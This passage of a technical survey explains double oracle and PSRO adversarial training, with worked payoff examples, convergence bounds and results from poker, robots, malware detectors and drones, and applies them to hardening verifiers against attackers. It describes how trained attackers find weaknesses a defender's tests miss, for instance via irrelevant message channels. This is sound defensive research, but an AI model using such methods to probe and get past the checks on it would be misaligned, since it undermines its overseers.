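Suppose the defender also has the fourth version, which stops all three exploits. At iteration 3, the attacker is mixing exploits 1 and 2. A single patch scores 0.5 against that mixture and the fourth version scores 1, so double oracle adds the fourth version. The algorithm stops at the next iteration without training patch 3. A defender therefore gains from combining patches when it trains against a mixture of opponents, but not when it trains against a single opponent.

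### Why it ends at an equilibrium

In a game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $m+n-2$ strategies remain to be added after the two starting ones. Every iteration except the last adds at least one, so double oracle stops by iteration $m+n-1$. The run in the table took five iterations, the maximum for its game.

Let $v$ be the value of the restricted game at the last iteration. Because $p$ and $q$ are an equilibrium of that game, the best saved row scores exactly $v$ against $q$. No unsaved row scores more, or the search would have found it. The maximum of $(Aq)_i$ over all rows is therefore $v$. By the same argument, the minimum of $(A^\top p)_j$ over all columns is also $v$, which gives

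$$\mathrm{Gap}(p,q) = v - v = 0 .$$

The defender's final mixture is robust even to attacks that were never added to the population, because the last search considered them and found none better than the saved attacks.

In the robot problem, a pure strategy is a path for the robot or a placement of sensors for its opponent. A mixture of placements gives each spot on the map an average penalty, so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds the robot's exact best response. McMahan and colleagues tested double oracle on maps of up to 269 by 226 cells, with between 16 and 328 sensor placements. It stopped after 14 to 47 iterations, despite the enormous number of possible paths. On one map with 92 placements, double oracle took 18 seconds, while solving the whole game as a single linear program took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran short of memory.

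### PSRO and the choice of mixture

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. The method uses reinforcement learning to search for the best neural network, since no shortest-path algorithm exists for that problem. A policy is a trained network that chooses actions. In each training episode, the program draws one saved opponent from the current mixture, and the new network learns to do well against the opponents it meets. The program then adds the network to the population and plays it against the saved opponents to fill in the payoff table. If each side has $K$ saved networks, adding one more per side creates $2K+1$ new pairings.

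PSRO also accepts any rule for weighting the saved opponents, whereas double oracle always trains against the equilibrium of the restricted game. Several familiar training schedules are special cases of PSRO.

| Weights on the opponent's networks | Resulting schedule |
|---|---|
| All on the newest saved network | Training against the latest opponent |
| Equal on every saved network | Fictitious play |
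| Equilibrium of the restricted game | Double oracle |
| All on the network still in training | Both sides learn at once |

Suppose the attacker has saved exploit 1 three times and exploit 2 once, and the defender has patches 1 and 2. Fictitious play weights the exploits 3 to 1 because it counts how often each has appeared. Double oracle ignores the duplicates and weights the two exploits equally, as the equilibrium of the restricted game does.

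Lanctot and colleagues worried that an equilibrium can give some saved opponents zero probability, so that a new network never trains against them. They therefore gave every opponent a small minimum probability. The new network then trains against a wider range of play, but its response to the equilibrium is somewhat less accurate.

The search does not have to use reinforcement learning either. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write each new policy as a readable program. In matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors, their best version lost by an average of 25 points to whichever of 43 hand-written programs did best against it. PSRO with reinforcement learning lost by 423 points on the same measure.

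### Stopping early can make the defender worse

A developer with a limited budget will usually stop PSRO before it finishes. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of the danger of stopping early. Both players choose from the same three strategies, and each entry in the payoff matrix is what the row player wins from the column player.

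| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Strategy 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both players start with strategy 1. Either could win 1 by switching to strategy 2, so the exploitability is 2. Double oracle adds strategy 2 for both players. In the restricted game, strategy 2 does better than strategy 1 whatever the opponent plays, so both players always use it. But strategy 3 wins 2 against it, which raises the exploitability to 4. A developer who stopped here would have a player twice as exploitable as the one they started with, although one more iteration would add strategy 3 and bring exploitability to zero.

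McAleer and colleagues' anytime double oracle saves the same strategies at this point but mixes them differently. It solves a separate game for each player, in which that player may use only saved strategies while the opponent may use any strategy. If a player uses strategy 1 with probability $x$ and strategy 2 otherwise, its expected winnings against the opponent's three strategies are

$$1-x, \qquad -x, \qquad -2(1-x).$$

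The worst of these is highest when $-x = -2(1-x)$, which gives $x = 2/3$ and a worst case of $-2/3$. Each player can therefore lose at most 2/3, and the exploitability is 4/3.

The ordinary restricted game leaves out strategy 3, so strategy 2's weakness against it doesn't affect the mixture. When the opponent can use strategy 3, it can exploit a player who relies on strategy 2, so the player hedges. In terms of attack and defence, the developer chooses the mixture of saved defenders by its worst result against all attacks, not only the saved ones.

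This choice also prevents exploitability from ever rising. For a defender with saved rows $R$, the anytime method finds

$$\max_{p \text{ on } R}\; \min_{\text{all } j}\; (A^\top p)_j .$$

Adding a row gives the defender more options to maximize over, while the minimum still runs over the same complete set of attacks, so the result cannot fall. The same argument applies to the attacker.

However, the anytime method can get stuck if it breaks ties the wrong way. Against the mixture of 2/3 and 1/3, strategies 2 and 3 both win 2/3. If the search returned strategy 2, which both players have already saved, the saved sets would never change and exploitability would stay at 4/3. The algorithm must pick an unsaved strategy whenever one ties for best. With that rule, it stops only at an equilibrium, after at most as many iterations as there are strategies. McAleer and colleagues note that it may be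 hard to find such new responses with reinforcement learning, and suggest rewarding a network for differing from the saved strategies.

The anytime method also needs many more searches. One way to solve the half-restricted game is to adjust the player's mixture with a no-regret method while repeatedly recomputing the opponent's best response. In the Leduc poker experiments with exact responses, this took 100 best-response updates per iteration. The neural-network version, anytime PSRO, keeps a single opponent in training while the mixture changes, which takes much less computation but loses the guarantee. In a simple game with continuous actions, anytime PSRO was still less exploitable than ordinary PSRO throughout, and ordinary PSRO took roughly 5 million episodes to become less exploitable than its random starting point.

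When best responses are exact, keeping the least exploitable mixtures found so far is a precaution that takes less work. It avoids shipping a worse defender but doesn't produce a better one. When McAleer and colleagues extended their example to nine strategies, double oracle's exploitability rose at every iteration except the last, so the starting pair would have remained the best on record until then.

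### How many iterations can it take?

The proof of termination allows roughly as many iterations as there are strategies, and a player who makes $k$ yes-or-no choices has $2^k$ pure strategies. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) showed in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that double oracle sometimes needs a number of iterations proportional to $2^k$, even in games that take only about $k$ states to describe.

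Their simplest case is a guessing game. One player picks a string of $k$ bits and the other wins by guessing it. This is the three-patch game extended to $2^k$ patches. Its only equilibrium uses every string, so double oracle must save them all to reach it. Double oracle reaches a good approximation much sooner. Once both sides have the same $t$ strategies, each side mixes them equally and exploitability is $1/t$. With 20 bits, reaching the exact equilibrium takes over a million iterations, but reaching an exploitability of 0.01 takes about 200.

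The bigger-number game is more troubling, because double oracle takes exponentially long to reach even a rough approximation of the equilibrium. Each player names a whole number from 0 to $n-1$, and the player with the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players name $n-1$. If both start with 0, the best response is 1, because it wins 2 points. In the restricted game with 0 and 1, both players always choose 1, and the best response to that is 2. Double oracle continues to add one number at a time, and exploitability stays at its maximum of 4 until $n-1$ is added.

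Saving the old strategies gives no advantage in this game because the restricted equilibrium puts all its weight on the newest, so double oracle does the same thing as training against the latest opponent. When $n = 2^k$ and the starting numbers are random, the expected number of iterations is still proportional to $2^k$.

Zhang and Sandholm's other constructions use more restricted games but depend on the algorithm making unluckier choices. The table lists their results for zero-sum games.

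| Game | Strategies each side needs at equilibrium | Starting strategies | Choice among ties | What takes exponentially long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the string | All $2^k$ | Any | Any | The exact equilibrium |
| Bigger number, with the bonus | 1 | Random | No ties arise | Even a rough approximation |
| Bigger number, without the bonus | 1 | Random | Worst possible best responses | Even a rough approximation |
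| One of $k$ small contests, drawn at random | 2 | Worst possible | Worst possible equilibria and best responses | Any error below $2/k$ |

The bonus removes ties. Without it, every larger number is an equally good reply to 0, so a search could jump straight to $n-1$ by luck, and it would climb slowly only if it always picked the smallest winning number. The construction in the last row requires the algorithm to accept best responses that gain nothing, so it fails if the algorithm adds a strategy only when it improves the score by some minimum amount. That rule does not help in the other three games.

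Double oracle usually does far better than these bounds. Zhang and Sandholm note that it tends to reach strong play within tens or hundreds of iterations, even in games too large to enumerate. The usual explanation is that many games have an equilibrium that uses few strategies. Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Online Double Oracle*, point out that if the equilibrium is unique, neither side uses more strategies in it than are available to the side with fewer options. A defender facing 20 possible attacks would then need to mix at most 20 versions, however many exist.

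Yet the bigger-number game has an equilibrium with one strategy per player, and adding best responses to restricted equilibria still takes exponentially long to find it. A small equilibrium means that a small population would be enough, but the method may not find that population quickly.

Two other changes to the method reduce the number of iterations in some games. Extensive-form double oracle combines the saved strategies' choices at each decision point, whereas double oracle picks one whole strategy at the start. A player who has saved a string of all zeros and another of all ones could then build any of the $2^k$ strings. This makes the number of iterations at most polynomial in the size of the game tree, but each iteration can require a lot of computation. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) showed that the total number of samples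 can still be exponential, because the algorithm solves each restricted game to a tolerance that shrinks exponentially. The paper's alternative, periodic double oracle, needs only polynomially many samples.

*Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead adds mixed strategies. A defender that picks one of the three patches at random counts as a single saved strategy, and adding it would immediately give the defender an optimal strategy. Finding the ideal mixed strategy is as hard as solving the game, so the method trains a rough mixed strategy alongside the usual best response and saves the average of that mixed strategy's versions during training. The method converged within a few iterations in many of the test games.

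### Choosing what to add

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, attribute PSRO's slow convergence to the information it uses. Most versions choose their mixture using only the payoff table of saved strategies, so they would choose the same mixture for two games with the same table, even if the strategies outside it were very different.

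They proved that for any rule of this kind and any number $N$, there is a symmetric game with $N$ strategies in which the rule either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after saving all $N$ strategies. The game's equilibrium can use any odd number $S$ of strategies, including one. A different way of choosing mixtures reaches an equilibrium of the same game within $S+2$ iterations. With $N = 100$ and $S = 1$, that is at most 3 iterations, compared with 99. But the faster method requires the payoffs of unsaved strategies, which nobody has in a large game.

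As a substitute, they estimate how good the population would be after each possible addition. Their measure is population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the saved strategies can achieve:

$$\mathrm{PE}(R,C) = \min_{p \text{ on } R,\; q \text{ on } C} \mathrm{Gap}(p,q) ,$$

where $R$ and $C$ are the saved defenders and attackers. The best responses inside the gap still range over the full game. Zhang and colleagues average the two players' gains, so their figures are half as large as this formula gives.

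Population exploitability distinguishes a poor set of saved strategies from a poor mixture of them. In the three-patch run, the exploitability of the restricted equilibrium went 1, 1, 0.5, 1, 0, while the population's went 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.33, 0. At iteration 4, the saved strategies were better than before, but double oracle mixed them badly. In McAleer and colleagues' example, adding strategy 2 lowered population exploitability from 2 to 4/3 but made the restricted equilibrium more exploitable. Anytime double oracle always plays the least exploitable mixture of its saved strategies, but it doesn't compare possible new strategies before adding one.

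Global PSRO compares candidate responses before adding one. Each round starts with several mixtures of the saved strategies, one chosen by an ordinary rule, such as taking the restricted equilibrium, and the rest drawn at random. A single network, which takes the mixture as an input, learns a response to each. The algorithm then estimates what the population exploitability would be with each response added, and keeps the response with the lowest estimate. It also keeps the opponent it trained to make that estimate, so each round adds two strategies.

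With exact best responses, the method keeps the guarantee of reaching an equilibrium if the ordinary rule it includes has that guarantee. There is also a bound for the games built to defeat ordinary rules. With $K$ mixtures per round, the expected number of iterations, counting one per added strategy, is at most

$$2 + \frac{2S}{1-(1-c)^{K-1}} ,$$

or $N-1$ if that is smaller. The constant $c$ depends on the game and reflects the chance that a random mixture leads to a useful response. For $S = 1$, the bound approaches 4 as $K$ grows. If $c$ were 0.01 and $K$ were 11, it would be about 23. The theorem therefore promises a large saving only if random mixtures have a good chance of turning up the right response, and it says nothing about games outside this family.

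Zhang and colleagues trained every method for the same number of game steps. In 13-card Goofspiel, where players bid cards to win prizes, they estimated population exploitability after 153.6 million steps. Global PSRO reached 0.046, compared with 0.193 for PSRO with restricted equilibria and 0.191 for anytime PSRO. The best of the other methods, which also shared one network across the population, reached 0.132. In tiny Kuhn poker, restricted equilibria did about as well as Global PSRO.

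Choosing candidates at random removed much of the benefit, as did training only against the ordinary rule's mixture. The gain therefore seems to come from comparing additions, not just from training more networks. A developer hardening a verifier could similarly train several candidate defenders, add each one to the population in turn, attack the resulting population, and save the candidate that leaves the smallest weakness.

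### Learning while the population grows

Double oracle solves a new game each time a strategy is added, while Dinh and colleagues' online double oracle lets each side keep learning as its set of saved strategies grows. Each player runs multiplicative weights over its saved strategies and regularly looks for a best response to the opponent's average play since the last addition. If the response is new, the player adds it and restarts with equal weights on all saved strategies.

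Since this is a no-regret method, a player can profit from a weak opponent, whereas an equilibrium strategy only protects it from a strong one. When both players use the method, the exploitability of their average strategies after $T$ learning steps is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k \ln k}{T}} ,$$

where $k$ is the size of the larger final population. Ordinary multiplicative weights achieves $\sqrt{\ln n / T}$ with $n$ strategies in total. The online method's bound is better only if $k \ln k$ is below $\ln n$. For $n = 2^{100}$, this means a population of at most about 22. The practical advantage is that nobody could store weights for $2^{100}$ strategies, while weights for the saved ones are no trouble. In the worst case $k$ equals $n$ and both advantages disappear.

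Restarting with equal weights discards what the player has learned about its older strategies. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) shows how to avoid this. Because payoffs are linear, a defender's total score against everything the attacker has played over $\tau$ steps is $\tau (A \bar q)_i$, where $\bar q$ is the attacker's average mixture. Evaluating a new defender once against that average and multiplying by $\tau$ therefore gives the total it would have earned if it had been in the population from the start. The method gives it the corresponding weight, $e^{\eta \tau (A\bar q)_i}$.

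Suppose two saved defenders have weights 2 and 1, and a new defender's reconstructed weight is 3. The new probabilities are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, so the older defenders keep their ratio of 2 to 1. A restart would give each of the three defenders a probability of 1/3.

Each addition contributes a term to the regret analysis equal to the logarithm of the factor by which the total weight grows. Here the total doubles from 3 to 6, so the term is $\ln 2$. If these terms sum to at most a constant times $k$, and the players set their learning rate accordingly, exploitability against the saved strategies is of order $\sqrt{k/T}$. This improves on the online method by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln k}$, which is about 2.2 for a population of 130.

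The condition on the costs fails if new strategies keep getting almost all the weight when they are added. Wang and colleagues measured the total cost per saved strategy in six settings and found at most 0.7 in Kuhn poker and 4.0 in random games with 250 strategies per side, up from 2.8 in those with 25. These results make the condition plausible but don't prove it, because the cost rose with the size of the random games and the measurements used one fixed learning rate rather than the one the theorem requires. The bound also leaves out the discovery gap, which is any gain from unsaved strategies.

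Too much weight on history can also be harmful, because after many steps even a small advantage in average score gives one strategy nearly all the probability. Discounted virtual double oracle divides the exponent by a number $\beta$ when it reconstructs the weights. A $\beta$ of 1 gives the undiscounted version, and a very large $\beta$ gives the equal restart. Wang and colleagues compared these methods after 200 exact best responses per player. The figures are the average of the two players' possible gains, divided by the largest payoff in the game.

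| Game | Equal restart | Virtual | Discounted, best $\beta$ | Double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.010 ($\beta=2$) | 0.005 |
| Four-card Goofspiel | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 ($\beta=50$) | 0.012 |
| Blotto | 0.026 | 0.092 | 0.009 ($\beta=2$) | about 0 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.248 ($\beta=2$) | 0.104 |

Reconstructed weights helped in three of these games, but in Blotto the undiscounted version was more than three times as exploitable as the equal restart. The researchers picked the best $\beta$ after seeing the results, and the best value ranged from 2 to 50, so a developer could not rely on the discounted figures.

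Plain double oracle did best in all four games, and in the other two that Wang and colleagues tested. The online methods reduce the work of solving the restricted game, but that step takes little of the compute in adversarial training. With 200 saved attackers and 200 saved defenders, the game is a table of 40,000 win rates, which a linear program can solve quickly. Most of the compute goes into the 400 training runs that produced the attackers and defenders.

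## Does robustness to a mixture of past attackers reach beyond it?

Double oracle's guarantee against unsaved attacks assumes an exact search, but a training run can miss an attack that works. The defender's performance against unseen attackers then depends on how closely they resemble the saved ones and how thorough the search was.

### The discovery gap

Wang and colleagues split exploitability into two parts. With saved defenders $R$ and saved attackers $C$, adding and subtracting the best saved responses gives

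$$\mathrm{Gap}(p,q) = \Big[\max_{i \in R} (Aq)_i - \min_{j \in C} (A^\top p)_j\Big] + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{disc}} .$$

The bracket is the exploitability within the population, which is what the two sides could gain by switching to strategies they have already saved. The discovery gap, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{disc}}$, is what they could gain on top of that from strategies they have not saved:

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{disc}} = \Big[\max_{i} (Aq)_i - \max_{i \in R} (Aq)_i\Big] + \Big[\min_{j \in C} (A^\top p)_j - \min_{j} (A^\top p)_j\Big] .$$

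The first bracket here is the gain from missing defenders and the second is the gain from missing attackers. Neither can be negative.

Double oracle always plays an equilibrium of the restricted game, so its exploitability within the population is zero. All of its exploitability in the three-patch game was therefore discovery gap, which only new strategies can close. At the third iteration, for instance, its exploitability of 0.5 came entirely from the missing exploit 3. After nine steps of the same game, fictitious play had already used every patch and every exploit, so its exploitability of 0.44 came entirely from mixing them badly, which more work on the mixture would fix.

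Now suppose the defender patches all three exploits. It scores 1 against every saved attacker, and the exploitability within the population is zero. If there is a fourth exploit that none of the patches stops, an attacker who finds it cuts the defender's score from 1 to 0, so the discovery gap is 1, the maximum. The developer's cross-play table would look the same if the fourth exploit did not exist, so no analysis of the saved win rates can rule it out.

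### New attackers that resemble old ones

Robustness does carry over to an unseen attacker if its results look like those of some mixture of saved attackers. Let $a_i$ be defender $i$'s score against the new attacker. Suppose that for some mixture $q$ of saved attackers,

$$a_i \;\ge\; \sum_{j \in C} q_j A_{ij} - d \qquad \text{for every defender } i \text{ in use.}$$

Averaging over the defender's mixture $p$ gives

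$$\sum_i p_i a_i \;\ge\; \sum_{j \in C} q_j (A^\top p)_j - d \;\ge\; \min_{j \in C} (A^\top p)_j - d .$$

The second step holds because an average of the defender's results against saved attackers cannot be lower than the worst of them. The defender's result against the new attacker can therefore be at most $d$ below its worst result so far.

In the three-patch game, a defender that picks each patch a third of the time scores 1/3 against every saved exploit. Suppose a new exploit fails 40% of the time against patch 1, 50% of the time against patch 2, and never against patch 3. A mixture of 45% exploit 1 and 55% exploit 2 comes within 0.05 of these rates, so the bound guarantees the defender at least 0.283. Its actual score is 0.30. For an exploit that beats all three patches, the closest mixture uses the saved exploits equally and $d$ is 1/3, so the bound guarantees only a score of 0.

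The distance $d$ compares attacks by their results against defenders. An attack can look unfamiliar and still be close to the saved ones if the same defenders stop it. A slight rewording of an old attack is far from them if it gets through.

The bound is of little use for a single deployed defender. With only one row in the table, $d$ is the drop in that defender's score, which is what the developer wanted to predict. The bound is more useful with several saved defenders, because a developer who has measured $d$ against all of them can change their weights in the mixture without measuring it again. But every round of the training loop adds a retrained defender that the measurement did not cover.

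The remaining question is whether new attackers tend to be close to the saved ones. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, expected them to be, because a new attacker learns in much the same way and so is likely to end up near a saved one. This is most plausible when the game has few distinct strategies and the new attacker uses the same training method and a similar budget. The argument against it is that a new attacker trains against the finished defender and is rewarded for results the saved attackers did not get, so training pushes it away from them wherever the defender still has a weakness to find.

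### Best responses that fall short

A response is an $\varepsilon$-best response if the true best response would earn at most $\varepsilon$ more. If a search finds that the attacker can gain 0.03, and the search can miss at most 0.05, the true gain lies between 0.03 and 0.08. Exploitability is the sum of the two sides' gains, so their errors add up. If the defender's search finds a gain of 0.02 and can miss at most 0.01, the exploitability lies between 0.05 and 0.11. If both searches find no gain, neither side can gain more than its own search could have missed.

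For a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, nobody knows $\varepsilon$. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) applies double oracle to a game where the attacker's search is exact but its opponent relies on deep reinforcement learning. When the learned search stopped finding improvements, the paper called the outcome an "empirical equilibrium" because it had no bound on what the search had missed. The exception was when the side trying to lower the score reached zero. The score cannot fall below zero, so that side's response had to be a best response. Similarly, an attacker that fools a verifier every time has certainly found a best response, but one that fails has shown only that exploitability is at least zero, which was already known.

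Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how much a trained attacker misses. They froze the agent under test, which made the game a single-player problem, and trained a network that looks ahead through possible moves to beat it. The attacker's winnings give the approximate exploitability, a lower bound on the true exploitability. In two-player Texas hold'em, they tested the attacker on three simple strategies whose exploitability they could calculate. They also ran local best response, an older method that searches a few moves ahead using a hand-written rule about poker. The figures are in big blinds, the game's basic forced bet, per game.

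| Strategy under test | True exploitability | Found by trained attacker | Found by local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Play at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The trained attacker found 99% of the available winnings against random play but only 69% against a player who always calls, so its error on one defender would have been a poor guide to its error on another. Local best response did well where the trained attacker did badly, because its rule assumes an opponent who always calls. Taking the higher of the two results recovers about 99% or more of the available winnings in every row, which is a good reason to test a verifier with several kinds of attacker.

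Timbers and colleagues also suggest recording how much training the attacker needs. A strong chess program with one hidden losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, because a perfect opponent beats both every time, but the first is much harder to exploit in practice.

### When the attacker's training gets stuck

Double oracle with trained attackers can stop because the training failed, and this false convergence looks like an equilibrium to the developer.

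Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero to play chess and attacked it at different stages of its training. The attacker learned to exploit the version trained on 50,000 batches of data but not those trained on 100,000 or more. The later versions were still far from perfect. With search, the program could beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 5 but no higher, and its network alone could not beat level 0. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed against the later versions because it never won a game by chance, so it had no successes to learn from.

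To fix this, they propose starting the attacker from a network that has already learned to predict the results of the agent's games against itself. A developer could also start from an attacker that beat an earlier version, or reward partial progress. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) provides some evidence for rewarding partial progress. Attackers on a simulated computer network achieved their goal more often when their reward tracked progress towards it, though an attacker without such a reward still lowered the defender's score.

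Some of the attackers in the Go experiment by Tseng and colleagues stalled too. One can check such an attacker by running it against a defender with a known weakness. If it cannot find that weakness, its failure against the real defender is little evidence that the defender is robust. Even an attacker that passes this check may miss other weaknesses, as the poker results suggest.

Training can also stall because the attacker's data leaves out moves it needs to learn about. PSRO normally trains each side's best response separately. To reduce the number of training games, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, had both sides play their current mixtures against each other and computed both new responses from the same recorded games. This halves the number of games, but the recordings cover only what happens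 after moves that the current mixtures make, and a best response may depend on a move that neither mixture uses.

In Kuhn poker, which is small enough for the records to cover every situation, the record-based method stayed close to ordinary PSRO. In Leduc poker, it stalled at a higher exploitability while ordinary PSRO kept improving. The researchers could detect the stall because Leduc is small enough to compute exact best responses. With a language model as the attacker, that check isn't available, and the same stall would look as if the defender had become robust.

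One remedy made the attacker more cautious by having it copy the current mixture wherever the records held too few examples of a move. Apart from estimation error, the attacker could then do no worse than that mixture. This helped, but an attacker that avoids unfamiliar moves is badly suited to finding new exploits, and exploitability remained well above that of ordinary PSRO.

Letting each side try out its unfinished response while collecting data worked better. When the sides did this half the time, the method came close to PSRO's accuracy with half as many training games. Adding a separately trained response every tenth iteration closed most of the remaining gap. Random moves were less effective. They helped most at a rate of 10%, and above 40% the results were worse than with no exploration.

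### Errors and costs in PSRO

Bighashdel and colleagues proved a guarantee for their exploration method. If each side deviates from its mixture with probability $\delta$ during data collection, and each new strategy is an $\varepsilon$-best response to the altered mixture, then at the end neither side can gain more than

$$\varepsilon + 2R\delta ,$$

where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. At a $\delta$ of 0.1 the second term is a fifth of the payoff range. At 0.5, the setting that worked best, it equals the whole range, and no player could ever gain more than that. The theorem therefore says nothing about the most successful version of the method. It also assumes that the search finds an $\varepsilon$-best response, which limited data may not allow.

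Errors can also change which method works best. Wang and colleagues tested this by introducing two kinds of error into exact best responses. The first replaced each decision with a random legal move with probability 0.1. The second kept the response exact but computed it against ten strategies sampled from the opponent's mixture. With exact responses, reconstructing a new strategy's past weight had beaten restarting with equal weights in both Leduc poker and four-card Goofspiel. With either kind of error, it did worse in both games. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the undiscounted history, which gives too much weight to early, noisy responses. Results proved for exact best responses may therefore be a poor guide for a developer whose attackers come from training runs.

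Measurements of progress contain errors. In 13-card Goofspiel, Zhang and colleagues estimated population exploitability with trained opponents. For anytime PSRO, the average estimate rose from 0.183 after 115.2 million game steps to 0.203 after 134.4 million. True population exploitability cannot rise as the population grows, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong. A weak trained opponent makes the population look less exploitable than it is, while a badly chosen mixture makes it look more exploitable.

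Such errors matter more when the algorithm uses the estimates to choose what to save. Zhang and colleagues found that a candidate could receive a low estimate even when the best mixture hardly used it, so they added a penalty for candidates with little weight. In smaller games, they could replace the estimates with exact values, but this improved the results only modestly, which suggests that the estimates were good enough to be useful there.

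Learning a response also takes far longer than calculating one exactly, where exact calculation is possible. Timbers and colleagues needed 150 seconds to train an attacker for Leduc poker, while an exact calculation took 30 millionths of a second. For chess and Go, where exact calculation is infeasible, they used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day.

It is unclear whether saving a population is worth the resources it requires. McAleer and colleagues found that, with learned responses, both PSRO and anytime PSRO produced Leduc poker strategies that were much more exploitable than those counterfactual regret minimization, a standard poker algorithm that does not train best responses, would have produced. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) compared learning methods on hidden-information versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe. PSRO was largely uncompetitive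 with ordinary policy-gradient methods, which improve the current strategy in small steps. In one game, several PSRO settings reached an equilibrium with some random seeds but not with others.

Bighashdel and colleagues found the opposite in three simulated games with continuous movement, where PSRO was less exploitable than two standard methods that train all agents at once. The two comparisons used different games and learning algorithms. Bighashdel and colleagues also had to estimate exploitability, by training three new opponents for twice the usual number of games and keeping the best. This is a stronger test than the training loop provides, but it still gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

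### Population-trained defenders against new attackers

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to move while an adversary added its own commands to theirs. The adversary's commands could be up to a quarter as strong as the robot's. A robot that always trains in wind from the north can learn to lean north, and then falls over when the wind comes from the south. Training against several adversaries, one picked at random for each attempt, should keep the robot from relying on the push coming from one direction.

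Each training run used a different random seed, so the researchers could test a robot against adversaries from other runs. Robots that had trained with one adversary did well against it and very badly against the others. Robots that had trained with three did well against almost all of them. Vinitsky and colleagues note that the adversaries from the three-adversary runs might have been weaker. They also tested the robots with eight changes to the friction of their body parts that were not used in training. The table shows the average reward for each type of robot.

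| Adversaries in training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| 1 | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| 3 | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| 5 | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |

The population of adversaries made a large difference for the one-legged hopper and a small one for the other two robots. The hopper benefited most from about three adversaries, possibly because the total amount of training was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population got less of it.

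However, none of the swapped adversaries had trained against the robot they were tested on. They came from the same training process as the robot's own adversaries, so the two groups were likely to be close in the sense of the bound above. Czempin and Gleave pointed out this limitation and ran the harder test, in which a new attacker trains against the finished defender.

They used two small games. In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. The defender trained for 25 million steps, either by self-play or against a population of 20 to 80 opponents that were also learning. The researchers then froze the defender and trained new attackers for up to 50 million steps, with 15 attackers for each type of defender. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat a self-play defender. They needed almost twice as many to beat one that had trained against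 80 opponents, but with enough training they did beat it on average. Every opponent trained for as long as the defender, so training against 80 of them took 81 times the compute of self-play but less than doubled the training an attacker needed.

The result also depends on when the attacker stops training. Attackers facing self-play defenders got worse after about 20 million steps, while those facing population-trained defenders kept improving, so by the end of training self-play appeared to give the more robust defender. But an attacker can keep its best checkpoint, so its later decline doesn't protect the defender. A developer who tests only the attacker's final version could misjudge which defender is safer.

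The second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only one player knows which is the real target, while the other has to work it out by watching. Czempin and Gleave hardened the player who has to watch. Training against a population of two opponents made it much more robust than self-play did, and four, eight or sixteen opponents did no better. To beat it, attackers needed at least as many training steps as it had used, and even with twice as many they won only narrowly. The researchers think two opponents were enough because Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows much more variety. This fits the distance bound, since a few saved attackers can represent most new ones only if there are few kinds of attack.

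Simple Push also shows how irrelevant inputs can create weaknesses. Attackers could not exploit the original game at all, but they succeeded once the researchers added a channel that let the players send each other any of 50 or more symbols. The symbols had no effect on the game and the best policy was to ignore them, but attackers learned to use them to confuse the defender. A language-model verifier reads far more text that it ought to ignore.

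Recent work on malware supports the idea that variety matters more than the number of rounds. *REPLICANT* (2026) trained detectors for 15 rounds against one of two attackers, then tested them against both. One attacker, also called REPLICANT, learns a general policy for disguising malware and explores many ways of doing so during training. The other, APG, optimizes each malware sample separately. Detectors trained against REPLICANT missed between 9.9% and 16.3% of attacks, including those from APG, which they had not trained against. Detectors trained against APG still missed 35.6% of APG's attacks and 62.4% of REPLICANT's. The paper attributes the difference to how much of the space of possible attacks the training examples covered.

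Robustness can also carry over from a single type of attack. *ASGARD* (2026) trained a drone defence only on interference with pitch commands, then tested it on interference with three other types of command. The defence completed 77% of its missions and crashed in 7%, compared with 49% and 35% for an earlier defence with the same training. However, the test covered a fixed list of command types, which is easier than facing an attacker that can search for whatever brings the drone down. In the cyber-defence study, all the newly trained attackers cut the defenders' reward well below its level against the fixed attackers.

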